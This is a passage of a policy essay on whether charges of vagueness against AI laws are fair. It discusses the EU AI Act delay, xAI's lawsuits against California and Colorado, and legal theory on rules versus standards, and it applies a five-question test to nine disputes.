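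The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. But if the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument in 2027.

Legislators rewrote one definition because it was unclear. AI that serves as a "safety component" of a regulated product can count as high-risk, and the preamble says that providers could not tell what the term covered. Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble adds that software meant only for convenience or better performance has no such function. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so software that adjusts a lift's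 speed to save energy would seem to count as a safety component if a fault could injure the passengers, even though it has no safety function.

The new ban on intimate images is far more exact than the one on manipulation. The preamble lists the body parts concerned, excludes cartoonish pictures, and allows changes to the background of an existing image. For systems not designed to make such images, it still relies on a standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but gives examples of them. Legislators probably found this ban easier to define because they agreed on what they wanted to stop, whereas they do not agree on where persuasion becomes manipulation.

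### Clearer rules or weaker ones

The case for the delay is fairly strong, though limited. Small companies that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, pay for tests, and perhaps pay again once the standards came out. If they guessed wrong, their tests could have measured the wrong errors and made people little safer. Some companies would have left the market, and others would have done the paperwork badly.

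But the delay will have lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The preamble says that one unit sold before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, and its maker will have a reason to argue that each update is not "significant". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

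Some changes also did more than clarify the Act. The change to the AI literacy requirement made it easier to obey mainly by requiring less. The Act had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff, but it was unclear what counted as sufficient. The drafters could have specified a level, but they instead required companies to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and the text says companies need not guarantee any particular level.

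The companies' letter had asked for simpler rules as well as more time, and Kaplan endorsed it when he announced Meta's decision. Some critics said openly that clarity was not their main concern. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objected to overregulation and to excessive demands on high-risk systems, so she found the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels had only given itself more time. By contrast, the European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

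A company can sincerely want its duties to be both clearer and lighter. Once the standards are available, a company that asked for them mainly for clarity will have less reason to seek another delay, so whether it seeks one should help to show which it wants more.

### Exemptions too vague to protect

Civil society groups have called the Act's exemptions vague. Under Article 6(3), a system used for a listed purpose such as hiring is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares for a decision a person will make. The company that sells the system decides whether it qualifies for the exemption.

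The maker of a program that summarises job applications for a recruiter could claim that it only does preparatory work and is therefore exempt from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But if the summary leaves out an applicant's best work, the recruiter may reject her without reading about it. In 2023 more than 100 organisations asked legislators to remove this exemption, because they expected companies to use it to classify their own products as exempt. Legislators kept it, but specified that a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and that a company claiming the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in a public database. Campaigners have also objected to the exemption for systems used exclusively for national security, a term that the Act doesn't define.

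Vagueness in an exemption helps the company, so few companies have asked the Commission to clarify it. The applicant can't easily challenge the classification, since she may not know the program exists. Regulators can ask to see the company's reasoning, which is a safeguard if they have the time. The original Act also required each entry in the public database to include a short summary of why the system was not high-risk, but the Omnibus deleted that requirement to reduce paperwork.

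## Vagueness claims against state AI laws in US courts

European companies that found the AI Act unclear had to persuade politicians to change it, but an American company can also ask a judge to strike down an unclear law. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data, and Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. In both suits it argued, among other things, that the law was unconstitutionally vague. The California judge was unconvinced by the vagueness argument at an early stage, and Colorado replaced its law before any judge had ruled on the wording.

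### The constitutional test

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily.

The Supreme Court explained the problem with vague laws in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school and was convicted under a city ban on noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court wrote that vague laws trap innocent people who had no warning, and let police, judges and juries decide cases by personal preference. If a vague law restricts speech, people may also keep quiet to be safe. But the Court upheld the ban because it did not expect "mathematical certainty" from language, and people could judge a noise against the school's normal activities.

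*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) made the vagueness test easier for business regulations to pass. The village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that displayed pipes near magazines about drugs complained that the phrase was unclear. The Court rejected the complaint, reasoning that businesses can read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe than under criminal law, and it is strictest about laws that may discourage speech. If a law plainly covers a company's conduct, the company can't object that the law is unclear as applied to others.

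In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court ruled five to four that a civil deportation law was too vague. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions, under a law that covered any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. Judges had to imagine an ordinary burglary and then estimate how risky it was, with no agreed way to do either. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test for criminal laws because deportation is such a severe penalty. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, doubted that civil laws deserve a more lenient test, since many of them now carry heavier penalties than criminal laws.

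Gorsuch's view would help an AI company that faces large fines. But the Court also said it had no objection to laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A court would normally apply "reasonable care" to an AI developer in that way, by looking at the tests the developer ran and any warnings it ignored.

A law can therefore have many borderline cases and still survive a vagueness challenge. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), which xAI cited against both states, the Court said that a law is too vague when nobody can tell what fact it depends on, not merely when that fact may be hard to prove.

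Most state AI laws regulate businesses and carry civil penalties, which favours the state. But laws that make a company publish something also affect speech, and xAI argued for the stricter test on that basis in both suits.

### California's list of twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system, but it doesn't limit what a developer may build. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain personal information.

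xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). In January it asked Judge Jesus Bernal to block enforcement while the case continued. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague. Bernal refused on 4 March.

The table compares the objections in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) with Bernal's answers. The answers come from extracts of his opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The objection about licensed systems follows Bernal's description of it.

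| Wording | What xAI found unclear | Bernal's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dataset" and "data point" | Whether they mean each separate source and each byte, or only broad categories such as public internet data | xAI uses "dataset" with ease in its own complaint, and has not alleged that the industry finds the term ambiguous |
| "High-level summary" | Whether it should be "100 words or 100 pages" | The phrase may be unclear by itself, but "a precise list" follows it |
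| "Including, but not limited to" the twelve topics | What else a developer has to add | A law with no list at all can be clear enough, so an incomplete list probably is too |
| Data used for "training" or for "development" | Which of the two the law covers | The court needs evidence about the legislature's intent and the industry's usage |
| Which systems the law covers | Whether it includes systems licensed from others | xAI has not alleged that it has any |

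Bernal's point about the list is convincing. Most of the twelve topics are questions with a plain answer. A developer knows, for example, whether it paid for its data. xAI also said it couldn't tell whether a "yes" or "no" would be enough on intellectual property. The statute requires developers to say "whether" the datasets include protected material, so the natural reading is that a yes or no is enough.

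He was less convincing about "data point". Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 billion web pages that contain 15 trillion tokens. Either figure could be the number of data points, and the second is 1,500 times the first. The law lets developers give a general range, but that doesn't help if the unit is unclear. xAI's comfortable use of the word "dataset" doesn't settle what a data point is. But a developer could easily solve the problem by stating which unit it had counted, and a judge seems very unlikely to fine a company that did so.

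Bernal also required xAI to show that the uncertainty affected its own business. In its motion, xAI had called the law vague "both facially and as applied", meaning in general as well as in its own case. Bernal wrote that the company had made clear that it was challenging the law only as applied, so he didn't have to consider difficulties another developer might have with licensed models.

xAI's arguments were also in some tension with each other. It told the court that it couldn't know how much detail the law demanded, but also that complying would destroy its trade secrets. If 100 words are enough, they probably won't give away much. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and xAI could reasonably fear the most demanding reading. But a judge who is told that a duty might be tiny has less reason to block it urgently.

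California could have removed much of this uncertainty itself. It wouldn't promise not to take action against xAI over the short disclosure, and Bernal treated this as part of the reason xAI was entitled to sue. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from January, gives some support to the complaint about "high-level summary", noting that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be and that the attorney general had issued no guidance.

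OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures by then. This suggests that a company can work out how to comply, or at least how to try, but Sokhansanj described both disclosures as general, OpenAI's particularly so. If the attorney general accepts them, the law will be easy to obey and the public may learn very little from it. A consumer who wants more detail can't use the vagueness doctrine to get it, because the doctrine protects people from laws they can't follow and doesn't cover complaints that a law demands too little of a company.

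The March ruling was preliminary. To win an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed, and Bernal found too little evidence in the record to conclude this about its vagueness claim. He added that later evidence might change his mind. He thought xAI's speech argument was stronger, with "a distinct possibility" of succeeding, but still not strong enough for an injunction. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California defended the law in July as a regulation of commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that xAI had not shown a First Amendment violation.

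AB 2013 has drafting flaws that even a final victory for California wouldn't fix. The legislature could have chosen either "training" or "development" and used it throughout, and it could have defined "data point". A federal judge can decide whether such flaws make a state law unconstitutional, but can't give the statute a binding interpretation, because California's courts have the last word on what a California statute means.

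### Colorado's definitions and xAI's questions

Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, required companies to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but stated reservations. Legislators later postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have to enforce it, said in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

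xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, has six counts. Vagueness is the fifth and takes up about four of the 75 pages. The suit focused mainly on free speech and equal protection, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports.

| Term | Definition in the Act | xAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk artificial intelligence system" | One that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision in a listed field such as employment, housing or health care | "Substantial factor" is so loose that it covers "virtually all uses of AI systems" |
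| "Algorithmic discrimination" | Use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a person's actual or perceived race, age, religion or other listed trait | Who has to perceive the trait? How do "treatment" and "impact" differ? |
| "Historical discrimination" | None | How far back does it go, and does it include the Irish and Italians in the 19th century? |

xAI quoted only part of the definition of a substantial factor. Under the Act, the factor also had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. Calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers were not high-risk unless they played that role. If a landlord asks Grok which of two applicants to accept and follows its advice, the Act clearly applies. If she has already chosen and uses Grok to polish the rejection letter, it doesn't. A summary of an applicant's references falls closer to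 the line, but it could alter her decision by leaving something out, so it would probably count.

An objection that a definition covers nearly everything is mostly about overbreadth. xAI also told the court that Grok is a high-risk system, because customers use it to make or support such decisions. It had good reason to say this, since a company must show that a law affects it before it can sue. But under *Hoffman Estates*, the admission would have made it harder for xAI to argue that the term is unclear.

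The questions about discrimination are better. A model might wrongly infer from an applicant's surname that she is Muslim and rank her lower. In ordinary discrimination cases, the employer's perception matters, but here the employer may never have thought about her religion. A court could sensibly treat the model's inference as the relevant perception, but the text didn't say so.

The word "unlawful" was also ambiguous. It could mean that the Act covered only treatment and impact that other laws already forbid, in which case decades of court decisions would help explain it. Or the Act might itself have made unequal results unlawful in fields where no earlier law did. The two meanings have very different consequences for a company, and a sentence in the definitions section could have specified which one applied.

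"Historical discrimination" is probably the vaguest of the three terms, but it appeared only in an exception. Under the Act, a company did not commit algorithmic discrimination by using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A company unsure whether its programme qualified could avoid the risk by not relying on the exception. xAI's deeper objection was that the state should not favour such programmes at all, and defining the term with a list of eligible groups and dates would have strengthened that objection.

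xAI also called "reasonable care" undefined and uncertain. The duty was narrower than its quotation suggests, because the Act limited it to risks arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". A developer that complied with its other duties and with the attorney general's rules would also be presumed to have taken reasonable care. By contrast, xAI made a fair point about the duty to notify the attorney general after a "credible report" of discrimination. It asked whether one consumer's complaint was enough, and a developer would have had 90 days to decide.

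The attorney general could have answered that question in a regulation. xAI argued that his power to write the rules made the problem worse, because he alone would also enforce them and could target his "political opponents". But rules issued before the duties apply can also cure a vague statute, as in Hart's workplace example. When xAI sued, the Act was due to take effect in less than three months, and the attorney general had not yet issued the implementing rules.

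### A pause without a ruling

On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. It made two equal protection arguments, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It said the Act "compels discrimination", because developers would have to distort their models' outputs to avoid liability for unequal results, and "authorizes discrimination" through the exception for diversity. Neither argument depends on the Act being vague, and the department was fairly sure what the definition meant.

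Three days later the court granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado to pause the case and enforcement of the Act. Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) reports that Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act while the state worked on rules and considered a replacement. Under the order, xAI would seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

Colorado repealed and replaced the Act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, eleven months after the original Act was due to take effect. The attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October on rules for the new law. Mills (2026) reported that month in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended and the litigation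 was continuing.

How much of this xAI achieved is unclear. The new law came five weeks after the suit, and no bill to amend the old one had been introduced when xAI filed. But Polis and Weiser had wanted changes since June 2024, and legislators had postponed the Act once. The suit probably added pressure to a process already under way. The vagueness count may have contributed very little, since the Justice Department ignored it and no judge examined it.

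A company can gain time in this way even if its claim is weak, because a state that doubts its own law may prefer a pause to a court fight. The state can also put the time to use. Colorado can now finish its rules before the new law takes effect, which it failed to do for the old one. But the people the original Act would have protected have had to wait, and no court has decided whether those protections were too vague to enforce.

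Federal opposition to the old Act continued after Colorado repealed it. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. This suggests that unclear wording was not the main concern, since officials worried about it would presumably have looked at the new text first.

In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI "nudification", the creation of realistic images that show an intimate body part missing from the original picture. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company argued that the law was overbroad and restricted speech based on its content, but did not make a separate vagueness claim. The judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed before suing. The ban stayed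 in force, and because the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, he did not rule on the law's wording. xAI appealed the same day.

### Frontier-safety laws

California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful models by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No suit against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act appears to have been reported by early December, although the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a frontier AI framework of the kind the law requires, and it cited that framework in its motion against AB 2013.

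A vagueness claim against SB 53 or the RAISE Act would probably be difficult. A developer can calculate whether it has crossed 10^26 operations, and the penalties are civil. Each company also writes the framework it must follow, so it could hardly argue that its own promises gave it no notice. Some terms in the definition of catastrophic risk, such as "meaningful human oversight", are open to dispute, but a court that accepted "high-level summary" might well accept those too. Sokhansanj saw a larger threat in xAI's argument about compelled speech. If the higher courts adopted it, it would cast doubt on many disclosure duties, including those in both laws, however precisely they were worded.

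The vagueness doctrine would matter more for Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, because the bill carries prison sentences and a court would apply the strict standard for criminal laws. A developer prosecuted under the bill's loose wording about matching human performance would have a much better argument than xAI had about datasets. The drafters could weaken that argument by having the new department publish a list of qualifying tests before anyone could be charged.

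## When a demand for precision is fair and when it causes delay

A judge in a vagueness case decides only whether a law is clear enough to stand. Legislators can also rewrite it or wait for better wording. Before they choose, they need to know how much precision the rule requires and whether a clearer version would satisfy its critics. Legal philosophers have written a lot about how precise a rule should be, and research on how industries delay regulation helps somewhat in judging a complaint.

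### What precision protects

Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gives Britain's 20% value added tax as an example of a precise law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Law and Language*. If Parliament had instead let tax collectors charge more or less at their discretion, shopkeepers couldn't have planned, identical shops might have owed different amounts, and a collector could have overcharged someone he disliked. The main reasons to want precise law are that it tells people in advance what is required, treats them equally and limits officials' power. These reasons apply to AI companies too.

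A court that settles a borderline case must also apply its answer to past conduct. Lawrence Burr pulled a chicken coop on iron wheels along an English road, where the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him because they put more weight on certainty in criminal law, but the appeal court put more on protecting road surfaces and told them to convict. Endicott suggests that the law may not have required either answer. If so, Burr broke a rule that did not clearly cover him until the court decided his case.

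Towing a chicken coop is a minor offence, but under Sanders and Casar's bill a developer could go to prison over what counts as a "broad range" of tasks. The case for precision is therefore much stronger for the bill.

### When open wording works better

Highway law sets speed limits, but it also forbids careless driving. People can drive badly in too many ways for any list or measurement to cover, so a legislature that insisted on precision would have to leave many of them legal. The ban on careless driving has borderline cases, since there is no exact amount of wear at which a tyre becomes unsafe, but drivers mostly manage to obey it.

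Endicott points out that lawmakers avoid ordinary vague descriptions such as "driving very fast". They either choose a number or use an evaluative standard such as "reasonable care", which requires people to work out what they owe to others. This suggests a way to sort complaints about AI rules. The phrase "some large number of American nationals", in Wittes's proposal for Anthropic, resembles "very fast", and a drafter could replace "some large number" with a figure without changing the rule much. A critic who wants a figure in place of "reasonable care" is asking for a different kind of rule, because no figure could serve the same purpose.

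In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answers the complaint that vague legal standards give people too little guidance. His example is a "reasonable speed" law that an Ohio court considered in 1917. When a driver passes a school on an icy afternoon, a limit of 50 kilometres an hour doesn't help her decide how much to slow down for the ice or the children, but a duty to drive at a reasonable speed makes her think about both. Waldron argues that standards guide people by engaging their judgment, and that they respect people's ability to decide as much as rules do.

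His later essay *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* describes the main difficulty. People first apply a standard to themselves, then officials apply it to them, and the two may disagree. While a driver and a police officer know the same roads and have seen similar accidents, an AI developer and a state attorney general may have very different ideas of how much testing is reasonable, and they have few court decisions to consult. A standard can still work for AI, but developers need some official guidance before anyone penalises them.

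### When AI rules should become specific

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI models, argues that lawmakers should generally write a detailed rule only if they understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, for example, follow rules on where to put hand-washing sinks. Nobody could write comparably detailed rules for capability thresholds in 2024, because experts disagreed about which safeguards a dangerous model needed and had no established way to test for danger. But lawmakers could already specify which facts developers must report about their models.

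"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting with broad principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, and having regulators and independent experts watch closely how companies apply them. The rules would become more detailed as regulators gained expertise. A government that adopts the broad principles without the close oversight may end up with a law too vague to bind anyone. California's SB 53 lets each company set its own risk thresholds, and its drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits.

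Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that a more detailed approach might be better if any of them is wrong. One assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because of their size. That is plausible for OpenAI but not for a small firm whose hiring software is covered by the EU AI Act, so vague wording that is fair to OpenAI could be unfair to the small firm.

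Detailed rules can also fail. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules but moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, yet people considered them too burdensome.

### What research on delay can add

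*The science of spin* defines "manufactured doubt" as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda, and its examples include asbestos companies and makers of opioids. Most charges of vagueness don't fit this definition, because the borderline cases are real. The claim that SB 1047 required developers to "guarantee" safety comes closer, because the bill's text ruled out that reading, though some critics may simply have misread it.

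Studies of other industries contain little about the wording of restrictions. *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* (Savell, Gilmore and Fooks, 2014) reviewed 48 articles and found that tobacco companies often argued that a limit would have unintended consequences, would face legal barriers, or was unnecessary because they already followed a voluntary code.

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes 12 arguments that people use to put off climate policy. It says these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. None of the 12 is about unclear wording. The nearest is "policy perfectionism", excessive caution about ambitious policies for fear of losing public support. Another, "all talk, little action", covers governments that announce ambitious targets without concrete measures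 to reach them, which is close to the complaint that a company's promise is too vague to bind it.

In *Intent in climate delay discourses*, Lamb and Mattila (2025) suggest judging whether a speaker intends delay by his interests, behaviour and track record, and by whether he keeps attacking policies without offering alternatives. They also treat many weak objections in quick succession as a warning sign. With an AI bill, this is weaker evidence of intent to delay, because a trade group's letter normally lists every objection its members have. Their approach also presumes that governments ought to act on climate change, whereas people still reasonably disagree about whether some AI restrictions are needed. A fair test for AI should therefore focus on the complaint and not assume that the critic ought to support the restriction.

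*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a related demand, for more evidence before governments regulate AI. It places a statement from the SB 1047 debate beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action, and asks readers to guess which is which. The resemblance proves little by itself. The doctor was wrong because strong evidence against smoking already existed, but the same statement could be right about a risk for which the evidence is thin.

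One argument against waiting for evidence is that waiting can keep people from getting it, since companies hold much of it and often don't have to share it. A demand for precision can have the same effect, because a legislature can hardly choose a good numerical threshold for what counts as a serious incident before any company has to report incidents.

### Five questions about a complaint

Legislators who hear that a proposed restriction is too vague could ask:

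1. Does the critic name a real borderline case?
2. Does the critic offer clearer wording, or accept it when someone else does?
3. Once the drafters supply a number, does the complaint change to "arbitrary"?
4. Does the critic accept equally open terms where they are useful?
5. Is the demand for precision in proportion to the penalty and to the cost of waiting?

A critic who demands precision should name a case that the text leaves unclear, so that drafters know what to fix. The case should be one that people bound by the rule are likely to meet, because anyone can invent puzzles about any law. If the text clearly covers the case, the objection is to the rule's breadth rather than its vagueness. Some honest critics will fail this test. A small company, for example, may sense that a phrase is unclear without being able to say where.

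A critic who proposes clearer wording would probably accept a clear version of the rule. But drafting is the legislature's job, and someone who could go to prison under a law has no duty to help write it. Whether a critic accepts clearer wording therefore reveals more than whether he proposes it. The new wording must also keep most of the rule's force, because deleting a duty also removes its vagueness.

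A critic who calls a standard vague and then calls the number that replaces it arbitrary may have a fair objection. Many numbers in AI law are poor measures of danger, and a critic can consistently want a rule that is both exact and well aimed. A critic who calls every standard vague and every number arbitrary, and never suggests an alternative, deserves more suspicion.

If a critic accepts "appropriate" but not "meaningful", he probably objects to something other than vagueness. He may have a legitimate worry about who will interpret the word, but a sharper definition won't resolve it. Critics can also be vague about what would satisfy them. In an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, 17 researchers set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague", because it was unclear what would count as meeting them and existing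 work had arguably already met them.

The cost of waiting is the hardest thing to assess. Suppose a vague law would cost companies $200 million a year in legal advice and abandoned products, and another year of drafting would remove this cost. If the vague law would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster during that year by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent $100 million of expected damage, so waiting would be cheaper. If it lowered the chance by 0.3 points, it would prevent $300 million of expected damage, and waiting would cost more than it saved.

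Although nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, the comparison explains why people should tolerate more vagueness in a rule against disasters than in one about labelling AI-generated pictures, if the penalties are similar. The comparison also assumes that the better wording will arrive on time, but the European standards bodies missed their deadline.

### The nine cases

The table applies the questions to one prominent critic, or group of critics, in each case.

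| Critic and target | Real borderline case? | Clearer wording? | Number called arbitrary? | Open terms accepted elsewhere? | Precision in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy on Weizenbaum's limits | Too little evidence | None offered | No number tried | Too little evidence | Weak case, as there was no penalty |
| US government on "human control" of weapons | Yes, such as missile defences | Offered wording at least as vague | No number tried | Yes, "appropriate" judgment | Yes for a treaty in force, no for starting talks |
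| Pentagon on Anthropic's terms | Yes, but its own example was weak | Exchanged drafts, but insisted on "all lawful uses" | No number tried | Yes, in OpenAI's contract | Yes for commanders during an operation |
| Ball on the superintelligence statement | Yes, a brilliant but harmless system | Suggested tests with an agreed pass mark | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | No for a statement, yes for a criminal law |
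| SaferAI on Anthropic's safety policy | Partly; its main point was that outsiders could not check | Preferred the earlier, exact requirements | No | Too little evidence | Yes, because the company judges itself |
| Trade groups on SB 1047 | Yes, "similar performance" | Stayed opposed after repairs | Partly; they expected it to be obsolete within a year | Too little evidence | Strong while perjury applied, weaker later |
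| Trade groups on SB 53 | Few; mostly overlap and breadth | Yes for definitions, but wanted vaguer disclosures | Partly; they objected to limits based on size | Yes, in federal whistleblower law | Weak case, mostly paperwork and civil penalties |
| Companies on the EU AI Act | Yes, such as how accurate a hiring tool must be | Wanted standards; too early to judge | Too early to judge | Few objected to vague exemptions | Yes, especially for small firms |
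| xAI on state laws | A few, such as "data point" | None offered, and a plaintiff need not | No number tried | Too little evidence | Weak for California's disclosures, stronger for Colorado's duties |

Most of these critics could point to a real borderline case, so legislators can rarely dismiss a complaint for lacking one. But a single borderline case, like xAI's "data point", doesn't show that much of the rule is unclear.

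The US government's choice of wording is the best evidence that clarity was a secondary concern. Both in Geneva and in the dispute with Anthropic, it preferred wording that was no clearer but left it more control. Governments can reasonably want control, but a drafter who answered the complaint about vagueness with more precise wording would have wasted her time.

Ball and SaferAI both do fairly well on the questions, although Ball opposed a restriction and SaferAI wanted tighter ones.

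There is little evidence about the effect of specifying numbers in proposed AI restrictions because drafters have seldom done so. MIRI's draft treaty is the clearest test, but many of its readers already favoured a slowdown.

Some rows also group together people who may have disagreed. The 2024 trade coalition had many members, and a few repairs might have satisfied some of them.

### The charge as a lobbying tactic

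Little direct evidence shows how AI companies use the charge of vagueness. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a paper on regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues governments consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are experts' impressions and don't show how often companies call a bill vague or whether doing so works.

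*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason and Susan Yackee, examined almost 1,700 public comments on US federal rules and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. If AI rules follow the same pattern, a company's complaint about an unclear duty is more likely to lead to an amendment than a charity's complaint about an unclear exemption.

CalChamber's *Vague, Broad Definitions Plague Bills to Regulate AI* (2025) made the charge as part of a public campaign against two California bills, one on employers' use of automated decision systems (SB 7) and one on AI products for children (AB 1064). Although the headline also calls the definitions vague, most of the complaints were about breadth. CalChamber objected that SB 7 covered employment decisions "no matter how minor", and that AB 1064 would cover technologies used in health care and education.

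CalChamber gave one concrete example. SB 7 allowed workers to "correct" data about themselves but didn't specify how, or who would settle disputes. A business coalition warned that a worker could change every entry showing she had clocked in late. Replacing a true entry with a false one isn't a correction in the ordinary sense, but the bill did lack a procedure. A sentence requiring employers to fix entries that a worker shows to be wrong would have solved much of the problem. CalChamber's article didn't propose one, but this is weak evidence of what it would have accepted, because lobbyists don't normally put amendments in articles for the public. Governor Newsom vetoed both bills that October, and he too objected to their breadth.

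Outsiders rarely get to see why a critic complains. Lamb and Mattila note that nobody can observe a motive directly and recommend judging intent from behaviour, in degrees of confidence. Climate researchers have sometimes had better evidence, such as documents showing that ExxonMobil discussed the risks of climate change internally while playing them down in public. The closest equivalent in these nine cases is Michael's memo, which suggests that the Pentagon cared more about being limited than about how Anthropic worded the limits.

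Financial interests are easier to find, but they don't show whether a complaint is right. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the milestones would be just as vague without them.

A sincere complaint can also cause delay. Companies correctly complained that the technical standards for the EU AI Act were missing, and legislators postponed the duties for hiring software by 16 months. The companies' sincerity doesn't help an applicant whom a badly tested program rejects in the meantime.

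A critic with money at stake can be right. The trade groups wanted a weaker SB 1047, but their complaint about its "similar performance" clause was fair, and the drafters had good reason to change the clause.
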